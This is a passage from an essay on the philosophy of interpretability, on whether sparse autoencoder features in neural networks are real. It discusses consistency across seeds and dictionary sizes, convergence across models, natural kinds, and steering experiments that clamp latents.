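This explanation has a problem, because Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than ReLU ones. Many latents in their ReLU dictionaries were very rare, and rare latents agreed least. So the ranking seems to depend on how researchers train each type.

Stable latents mattered much more to the model than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed each group separately, taking out four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. Removing the unstable latents slightly worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents but only 11% of those for stable ones, which more often described phrases and broader meanings. Stable latents would be expected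 to matter more for reconstruction, because training changes a dictionary most where the error is largest. The effect on the model's predictions is better evidence of their importance, since the SAEs weren't trained on those predictions.

Taken together, the unstable latents from one dictionary covered much the same part of the activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. Their SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different seeds divided the plane in different ways.

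In GPT-2, the shared region was much bigger than a plane. The directions of the unstable latents had an effective rank of 59–65%, meaning they spread over about 450 to 500 of the space's 768 dimensions. Any two regions that large will overlap a great deal, so the stronger evidence is that the few most important dimensions from one dictionary also described the unstable latents in others well. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

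They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high-scoring labels. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than high-scoring labels do, which is good evidence that stable latents reflect something the network learned.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

All 96 dictionaries had the same number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes, using eight for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones).

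To test completeness, Leask and colleagues "stitched" latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a latent had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.7, adding it usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. If it did have a counterpart, adding it usually increased the error because the combined dictionary represented the same thing twice, so they had to remove the counterpart. In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3.

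An ambitious realist can accept this result. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a small dictionary will find the most common features and miss the rest, so a larger dictionary should find real features that the small one missed.

The results on atomicity are harder to accept. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary. It had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

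This doesn't show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some parts look accidental, such as "Californian cities" in the breakdown of the Android operating system. But many of the meta-SAE's latents closely matched those of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations, as we'd expect if large dictionaries often store combinations, like the nine coloured shapes. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the right list of units, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

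### Each type of SAE finds what fits it

Researchers also choose the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If three concepts sit at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one line, any such latent that is active for the middle concept is also active for at least one of the other two. TopK latents compete with each other, so the regions where they are active can have more complicated shapes. But TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and that every concept needs the same number of latents.

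Hindupur and colleagues tested how well a latent picked out each cluster of points in two dimensions. They used the F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent is active on the whole cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others and at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it could use more latents than the cluster had dimensions. The other types adjusted the number of latents they used.

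Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. It scored 1 on both of the two-dimensional clusters. The comparison favors SpaDE because they designed it for these kinds of data. They acknowledge that it makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they tested only concepts that exclude each other.

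Their argument both helps and hurts the realist case. If two types of SAE disagree, one of them may have the wrong assumption, so the disagreement doesn't show that there are no correct units. But dictionaries of one type can agree because they share an assumption. If the sparsity penalty leads every seed to the nine coloured shapes, the result will be stable and still not be what the network stores.

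### When is there only one answer?

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which a set of data has only one sparse description. They assume that every data point is an exact sum of at most *k* directions from a fixed dictionary, that no point can be made from that dictionary in two different ways using at most *k* directions, and that the data include enough examples of every combination. Under these conditions, any method that rebuilds the data exactly with at most *k* directions per point must find the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. For example, six directions in four dimensions, with two active at a time, form 15 possible pairs, and three random examples of each pair, or 45 points in all, are enough.

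Real dictionaries don't meet the requirement of exact sums. The larger TopK dictionary in the table above leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may come from sparse structure the SAE missed, and some may come from structure that isn't a sum of a few directions, such as concepts that trace curves.

If one dictionary contains the latents of both P and Q from the earlier clock example, it can describe 2 o'clock with either pair, which violates the requirement that no point has two descriptions. Real dictionaries that contain several directions for one plane, or many near-duplicates, probably have the same problem. Two SAEs could then learn identical directions but activate different latents for the same point.

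In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured this kind of disagreement on Pythia-160M, using TopK dictionaries with 40 active latents per token. Paired directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active in either dictionary for a given token were active in both, so the two dictionaries shared roughly 23 of their 40 active latents.

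Real data also can't include every combination. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active has more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained theirs on a billion tokens. The answer could still be unique, because Hillar and Sommer's numbers are sufficient for uniqueness but may not be necessary. Nelson and colleagues prove approximate uniqueness under milder conditions. Roughly, the reconstruction error must be low, directions that are active together must be distinct enough, each latent must be active in varied combinations with others, and the latents' strengths must vary.

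The coloured shapes fail to single out one dictionary mainly because their strengths are fixed. Even the dictionary of six isn't unique, since we can add any vector to all three colours and subtract it from all three shapes without changing any object. If colour and shape varied separately in strength, this shift would alter some objects. The dictionary of nine would fail too, because no combination of its directions can produce an object with "red" at 2 and "square" at 1. So a realist has a reason to look for inputs in which the strengths of two concepts change independently.

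Finally, the training method has to find the best answer, and SAE training may not. The loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, and the encoders are very simple. Nelson and colleagues tried to fix this by allowing negative values, penalising overlap between directions that are active together, and computing the latents in several steps. On artificial data with 4,096 random planted directions, these changes raised the similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the full version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions they tried, but the similarity fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. It could also mean that Pythia's activations don't have a unique sparse description.

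### No fact, a missed fact, or a fact about subspaces

If there is no fact about which dictionary is correct, better methods will reconstruct more of the activations, but the dictionaries they produce will still differ in individual latents. Dennett's view that one set of data can contain two equally real patterns allows for this, as does Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Researchers could make their dictionaries agree by adding a rule that picks one answer. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), for example, describes a way to train SAEs with their latents in a fixed order. But agreement produced by a rule is weak evidence for realism. Principal component analysis, for example, gives nearly the same directions every time, but few people think those directions are a network's features.

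Instrumentalists have trouble explaining why about half the latents in the larger TopK dictionaries reappear with nearly every random seed, and why so few do when the network has random weights. They can answer that the dictionaries being compared all have the same size and design. That answer would be less convincing if the same latents also appeared in dictionaries of other sizes and types.

Realists who think there is one correct dictionary have to say that current methods miss part of it. Song and colleagues show that this is possible in simulations where they planted 80 features and trained dictionaries with 160 latents. The best matches between a dictionary and the planted features averaged a similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77 because their spare latents differed. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree even if each contains nearly all the right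 directions.

On this view, better methods should bring dictionaries with different seeds, sizes and designs closer together, with rare latents catching up with common ones. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* provides some evidence for this. In SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. Researchers who stop training when the error levels off may therefore see more disagreement than they would if they trained for longer. Longer training may not remove all of it, though. In Liu's experiment, the average similarity levelled off at 0.73. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents settled at about 8%.

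The facts might instead be about subspaces. Single latents would then keep varying, but methods that look for whole groups of directions should agree. The interpretability company Goodfire has proposed such a method, which assumes that only a few groups are active at once and lets each group cover several dimensions. If training with different seeds produced the same groups in a real model, that would strongly support structural realism. The support would be weaker if the groups were as large as the region Gerasimov and colleagues found, since we can learn little about any particular concept from a 450-dimensional subspace.

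The facts are probably not all about subspaces, because many single directions are stable. A structural realist could treat these as one-dimensional subspaces and expect larger ones where different seeds give different directions. The example of the coloured shapes shows what might remain when the choice of latents is arbitrary. Changing a red square to a blue one means replacing "red" with "blue" in the dictionary of six, and "red square" with "blue square" in the dictionary of nine. Both replacements add the same vector to the activation, and the vectors for all changes of colour lie in one plane.

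## Does convergence across models show that features are natural kinds?

Different dictionaries trained on the same network share some latents. If separately trained networks also shared features, a realist could make the bolder claim that features match divisions that existed in the world before anyone built a network. Philosophers call groupings that reflect such divisions natural kinds. Brzović (2018), in *Natural Kinds*, gives fundamental particles, chemical elements and biological species as standard examples. By contrast, things that weigh less than a kilogram do not form a natural kind.

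### What makes a kind natural?

We rely on kinds to make predictions. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we expect the next piece to conduct it too. If one man in a room is a third son, we don't expect the next man to be one.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to explain this difference. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after 2030.

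W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that two green emeralds are more similar than two emeralds that are merely grue, and that predictions work when we group similar things together. He thought people are born with a sense of similarity shaped by natural selection, since animals that group things badly tend to die young. He also thought that science later improves on this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes two accounts of what a kind is. Essentialists hold that all members of a kind, and nothing else, share some essential property, as all gold atoms have 79 protons. This works badly for species. Richard Boyd proposed instead that a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Robins tend to have red breasts and a certain song and size. A robin can lack any one of these properties, but common descent and interbreeding keep them together,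 so we can predict the rest from a few of them.

Training does for a network roughly what natural selection does in Quine's account, because it changes networks that make bad predictions by grouping their inputs badly. But Goodman's problem remains, because a network trained before 2030 would have the same loss whether it learned "green" or "grue". The data alone therefore can't explain why it would learn "green".

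### The argument from convergence

Besides their claims about features and circuits, Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that different networks learn the same ones. This is the universality hypothesis. If it is true, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, researchers might be able to draw up a periodic table of circuits and consult it whenever they study a new model. A realist can turn the hypothesis into an argument:

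1. Separately trained networks learn the same features.
2. This would be unlikely if features depended only on the accidents of training.
3. The best explanation is that features track divisions in the world, which a network has to learn in order to predict well.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, would explain why such divisions exist. Most details of a physical system make no difference to things far away. The path of each molecule in a hot-water bottle has no effect on someone across the room, but the temperature might. The hypothesis is that a short summary usually captures everything that matters at a distance, that many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that these are mostly the concepts people already use. Agreement between networks supports the second claim, but it supports the third only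 if people can also recognise what the networks agree on.

### Shared neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in the same layer of another copy whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts. Many had none with a correlation above 0.5:

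| Layer | Neurons without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Part of the mismatch comes from matching neurons one to one. One network might use six neurons to cover a subspace for faces where another uses five, which leaves one neuron without a match. In the second layer, a weighted sum of two or three neurons from one network predicted each neuron in the other almost as well as a weighted sum of the whole layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the particular directions that span them. They didn't fully understand why even the weighted sums predicted poorly in the last three layers.

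Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model. Because the best of tens of thousands of candidates will correlate fairly well by chance, they subtracted the highest correlation the neuron reached with a randomly rotated copy of the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the other models, was more than 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

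Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. One responded to medical text, and another made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. Universal neurons were usually off and occasionally very active, as we'd expect of neurons with a single meaning, while the values of most other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that more than 80% of the neurons that are universal at one stage of training remain so at later stages, and that removing universal neurons makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

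Gurnee and colleagues used the same architecture and data for all five models to make universality as likely as possible, so neurons in less similar models would probably match even less often. But if features are directions, two networks could have all the same features even if none of their neurons matched.

### Matched features

There is less evidence about matched directions. The Arabic-script latent had a close counterpart in a second network, but many latents in McCann's Pythia models behaved differently from one model to another, even after the best rotation. Thasarathan and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once (cited in Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*). A joint dictionary has to reconstruct every model's activations, so some of the agreement comes from the method.

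Mahner and colleagues compared models without matching directions. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models, recorded how similar each model's activations were for every pair of photographs, and broke each model's table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of scores, one per photograph. Pictures of bread and fruit, for example, would score high on a dimension for food. Because the photographs were the same for every model, researchers can directly compare lists from different models.

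They scored each dimension's universality from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (reappears exactly in every other model). The highest score was 0.54, well short of the ceiling of 0.84, which was the typical agreement between repeated runs on a single model. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

Human raters saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed. This is good evidence that vision models converge on some concepts that people also have. But it may overstate how much those concepts resemble natural kinds, because the collection contained 12 photographs for each of 1,854 categories that people had chosen, and the method looks for sets of photographs that a model treats as alike.

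### Shared spaces

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues compare whole activation spaces instead of single units. They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are like those shadows because both are produced by the same underlying world.

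Huh and colleagues tested this with images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's activation space and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's space. The image's score is the fraction of neighbours that appear in both lists, so three matches give 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores, but the scores reached only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. With 1,024 images, two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

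"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence across models. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The preference for simple solutions could also explain why a network would learn "green" and not "grue".

They also prove a result about an idealised world. Some models learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things that don't. In the ideal case, if we multiply two of the model's embeddings coordinate by coordinate and add up the results, we get the pair's pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

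PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

Suppose lighthouses appear in 1% of scenes, the sea in 10%, and both together in 0.8%. If they were independent, they would appear together in only 0.1% of scenes. They appear together eight times as often as that, so their PMI is ln 8, about 2.08. If every thing had exactly one image and one word, the two words would occur together as often as the two images. A language model and a vision model would then both arrive at 2.08, and their representation spaces would be the same up to a rotation.

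Real words and images don't correspond exactly, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases, but they found that more detailed captions, which should match the images more closely, raised the scores.

Even perfect convergence of this sort wouldn't determine a set of features. The dictionaries P and Q from the clock example describe the same space with the same distances, but have no direction in common. To infer shared features from a shared space, a realist needs a further assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) identifies sparsity of the shared representation as the assumption behind dictionary learning.

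### Translating without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger claim about text models. If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate embeddings from one model to the other by matching the overall shape of the two arrangements, without knowing which embeddings belong to the same text.

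Jha and colleagues trained their system, vec2vec, on a million embeddings from one model and a million embeddings of different texts from another. During training, its translations had to resemble real embeddings from the second model, return close to the original embeddings when translated back, and preserve the similarities between texts. The researchers then checked whether each translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For 18 of the 20 combinations of source and target model, more than 90% of translations were.

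The texts in this test came from the same collection as the training texts. On medical records, success ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models, and both models in the pair that reached 100% were built on BERT. Translating to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

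This is still impressive, because vec2vec could not have worked if the models' geometries were unrelated. But Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and the same type of data, so they don't claim that all good models converge. Their test also doesn't involve individual features.

### Why larger models look more alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities between inputs in one model's representation space with those in the other's, and equals 1 for a perfect match.

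CKA can also be calculated from the correlations between the two models' neurons. With only two inputs, any two neurons correlate perfectly, because a straight line passes through any two points. With *n* inputs, the squared correlation between two unrelated neurons averages 1/(*n* − 1). That is tiny for 1,024 inputs, but two wide models have millions of pairs of neurons, and CKA adds up their contributions. If both models produce pure noise in *d* dimensions, CKA comes to roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*):

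| Dimensions | CKA between two sets of noise, 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.8 |

Real activations usually vary along fewer independent directions than noise does, so they inflate the score less, but the problem still grows with width.

Deeper models also give more chances of a high score. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

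Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image goes with the wrong one. They recalculate the score for every pair of layers, keep the highest, and repeat this many times. They then find the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescale the original score:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose a small model scores 0.36 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both have a corrected score of 0.20, so the large model's apparent advantage comes entirely from its size.

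Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the method of Huh and colleagues. CKA's correlation with the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They say the trend largely disappeared, though 0.45 still leaves room for a weaker one. The correlation for the measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. That measure's chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the model's width. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise links performance to similarity only under this measure.

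Models also disagreed on the exact distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall shape of the space. They present this as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, since two spaces with the same shape would also have the same neighbours.

Agreement on neighbours may be enough for Quine's notion of similarity, which was comparative. We can say that a robin is more like a sparrow than like a trout without measuring any distances. But it isn't enough for natural kinds. In the example of clothing sizes, measuring in inches or in centimetres would give the same result about which customers are closest in height, though the division into sizes is arbitrary. Models could likewise agree on every neighbour even if there were no boundaries for their features to match.

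### Do models agree because people made them alike?

Models may converge because developers train most of them on similar web pages or photographs, using a few architectures and similar training algorithms. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. A shared bias towards simple solutions could also produce convergence. If that bias leads every network to use "green" rather than "grue", their agreement is evidence about the networks, not about emeralds.

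An obvious way to test this objection is to vary the suspected causes and see whether the agreement persists. Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models trained on the same images and found no significant effect of architecture on universality. Using a larger set of training images also made no significant difference, although that comparison involved only 12 models. Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (*r* = 0.74), which do not learn to see from web photographs.

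These results make architecture an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out human influence. People took the photographs in all the large training sets and chose their subjects. Mahner and colleagues also found that universality had risen in eight of nine models given extra training to match human judgments of similarity. A realist can say that both people and models were moving towards the structure of the world, while a sceptic can say that "universal" here partly means "human-like", and that macaques see much as we do.

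A realist can also argue that a preference for simple solutions wouldn't help networks with new data unless the world were simple in the relevant way. Goodman's answer was that what looks simple depends on which words are basic. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, would have to mention 2030 to define "green", so "green" would look like the complicated concept to them. The realist therefore has to explain why our vocabulary, or the network's, is the right one for measuring simplicity.

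### The Umwelt hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers et al., 2026) offers a different explanation of convergence. An animal's Umwelt is the world as it can sense and act on it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but they don't see red. A neural network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its data, architecture and objective. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems develop similar representations where their circumstances overlap, not because they are all approaching one best model of reality.

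The two hypotheses disagree most about the differences between models. If there is one best representation, departures from it are errors and should shrink as models improve. Bosch and colleagues expect many differences to be systematic and useful. They point out that most image classifiers rely on texture, whereas people rely on overall shape, and that better performance doesn't always make a model more like a brain.

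Some of Mahner and colleagues' results fit this well. They examined 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simpler image-processing tasks had the least. In another comparison, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored about 0.10.

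Huh and colleagues can accept all of this, because they exclude systems built for one narrow purpose. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal. Bats and rats, for example, sense the world very differently, but both need to detect solid obstacles. The two groups still disagree about whether the differences would disappear in very large, general models, and current evidence can't settle that.

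The Umwelt hypothesis doesn't show that there are no natural kinds. The patterns on a petal reflect ultraviolet light whether or not anyone can see it. The philosopher John Dupré has argued that things fall into many overlapping kinds, all of them real, and that the kinds we should use depend on our purposes. A realist who follows Dupré can agree with Bosch and colleagues about why models differ, but has to give up the idea that one list of features is correct for all models.

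### Agreement doesn't fix content

Suppose two networks each have a direction that responds to dogs and, in poor light, to horses, and the two directions agree perfectly. Each direction might stand for "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might stand for "dog or dimly lit horse" and never be mistaken. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take this puzzle from Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. They argue that measures of alignment can't solve it because they show only that two systems respond in similar ways. Two networks could also share a mistake. If most dogs in the training photographs are on grass, both might learn a direction for "dog on grass".

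One reply comes from theories that tie content to function, on which a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system deal with dogs. Evolution can give animals' states their functions, and Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that learning can give states functions too. To find a direction's function, researchers need to study which later parts of the network use it and what for, as they did with the curve detectors. Work on circuits is therefore better evidence about content than any comparison of spaces.

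*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but finds it unclear what they are supposed to be converging on. Huh and colleagues describe a probability distribution over events in the world, which isn't a representation. Huh and colleagues could answer that models converge on a representation of the distribution's statistics, such as the pointwise mutual information of lighthouses and the sea. But statistics about how often things occur together don't settle which groupings are natural kinds.

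### Real in the world and real in the network

Whether a feature matches a division in the world is a separate question from whether a network uses it. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers by placing them on circles. Gurnee and colleagues cite research showing that networks can learn several algorithms for the same task. Even if no other network used those circles, they would still be the variables this one uses to compute its answers.

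The features that models don't share may also be important. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones described the model's similarities. By this measure, a dimension's importance was almost uncorrelated with its universality (the typical correlation within a model was 0.08). So the dimensions that raters found meaningless weren't just noise in the description of a model, although this test doesn't show how they affect the model's behaviour.

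In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers could locate a representation of such a distinction and predict the effects of changing it, but still be unable to say what it stands for. It is an open question whether trained models contain any such representations. Pierucci and colleagues also note that two models could converge on the same one, in which case their convergence would be evidence against the part of the natural abstraction hypothesis that concerns human concepts.

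Conversely, many networks can share a feature that none of them has learned. Heap and colleagues found single-word latents in random networks, and these latents could turn up in any number of such networks because the words are in the input text.

Features might also be natural kinds of network part. Curve detectors, for example, recur in many vision models. On Boyd's account, they could form a kind if training on images of ordinary objects is the mechanism that makes their response to curves occur together with their usual inputs and outputs. A researcher who found one of these properties in a new model could then predict the others, just as a biologist who identifies a kidney can predict much of its structure. Curve detectors could be a natural kind in this sense even if curves are not. A feature found in only one model doesn't support such predictions about other models, but an explanation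 of that model still has to account for it.

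## Does causal control show that a feature is real?

A feature found in only one model may still have an important effect on that model's behavior. The obvious test is to change the feature and see what the model does. Many researchers treat a successful change as the best evidence that a feature is real. Ian Hacking argued similarly that electrons are real because scientists can use them to affect other things.

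### Spraying electrons

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking describes physicists who were looking for free quarks by measuring tiny electric charges on a ball of niobium. They sprayed the ball with positrons to raise its charge or with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". The physicists understood what electrons do well enough to use them as a tool for studying something else, and they could go on doing so even if the theory of electrons changed. Philosophers call Hacking's view entity realism, because it supports belief in the entities without belief in the whole theory.

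James Woodward holds that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Woodward adds that the intervention must affect the outcome only through the thing we meant to change. If a machine pushed the needle down and also seeded the clouds, a storm that followed would not be evidence that the needle causes storms.

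The philosopher Timo Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept, combining prediction and manipulation. The part must be active when the input contains the concept, and changing the part must change the concept's role in the network's predictions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts these conditions and quotes his example, in which a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

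An electron gun works only if there are electrons, but a researcher can add any direction to an activation, whether or not the network uses it. Being able to manipulate a direction is therefore no evidence that it is a feature. The evidence has to come from how the network responds, and even that can mislead. For example, the second neuron in the toy layer with three arrows roughly meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for DNA, but it is not one of the three features.

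### Clamping a latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model by clamping latents, which means fixing them at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the procedure out as equations. For each token, it goes as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the activation *x* to get the value of every latent.
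2. Decode these values, and subtract the reconstruction from *x* to get the error.
3. Replace the value *z* of one latent with the chosen value *α*.
4. Decode again, add the error back, and pass the result to the next layer.

The other latents and the error cancel out, which leaves

new activation = *x* + (*α* − *z*)*d*

where *d* is the latent's direction. So clamping just adds a multiple of one direction.

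Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for transit infrastructure at five times the highest value it had reached on real text. Before the change, the model answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. With the latent clamped, it answered "Walk across the bridge". When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

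Templeton and colleagues wanted to establish that a concept is reliably present when its latent is active, and that changing the latent produces relevant behaviour. To test the first claim, they had another model grade about 1,000 examples for each of four latents, which they had chosen for being easy to interpret. The strongest activations all fitted their labels. (Freiesleben's first condition is the converse, that the latent is active whenever the concept is present.) The steering results were an independent check, because the dictionary had learned only to rebuild activations and the labels came only from the inputs that activate each latent. If the latents had nothing to do with how the model uses these concepts, it would be odd for the labels to match the effects of steering on its output.

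However, clamping a latent at several times its maximum changes the activation drastically. Suppose the activation in the toy layer is (0.9, 0.1), which is nearly pure Arabic script, and the DNA latent never exceeds 1 on real text. Clamping that latent at 5 adds 5 × (−0.5, 0.87), which gives (−1.6, 4.45). The DNA readout rises from 0 to about 4.7, and the Arabic script readout falls from 0.9 to 0. The new activation is also about five times as long as the old one, so later layers receive an activation that no text would have produced.

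### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of steering on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a public set of dictionaries. Some latents worked well. One with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and clamping it made the model write about coffee. Others behaved less predictably. (Their scale for strength isn't the multiple of a maximum that Templeton and colleagues used.)

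| Label | Strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | 2 | Favourite drink changes from a margarita to coffee |
| Tennis | 1 | Favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | Favourite sport becomes tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Favourite drink becomes coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 and 8 | Favourite drink becomes hot tea, and coffee comes later; at 8 the grammar starts to fail |
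| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird changes from a hummingbird to an American robin |

The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Steering worked best in the middle of the network, tended to cause chaos in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but steering with them had different effects.

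One of the three latents was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". This latent meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for the string "coff", though not for coffee. Ronge and colleagues reasonably count it against the claim that dictionaries find human concepts. But a realist who accepts features about spelling can count it as a success, because the latent's activity and its effects agree and only the label is wrong.

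The tennis result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ronge and colleagues show only one continuation for each setting, with a fixed random seed. A small push in any direction might have turned baseball into soccer, and steering with random vectors of the same length would have tested this. The robin result is harder to dismiss because the robin appeared at three strengths. Ronge and colleagues say they give examples, not a representative sample, so their work doesn't show how common such failures are.

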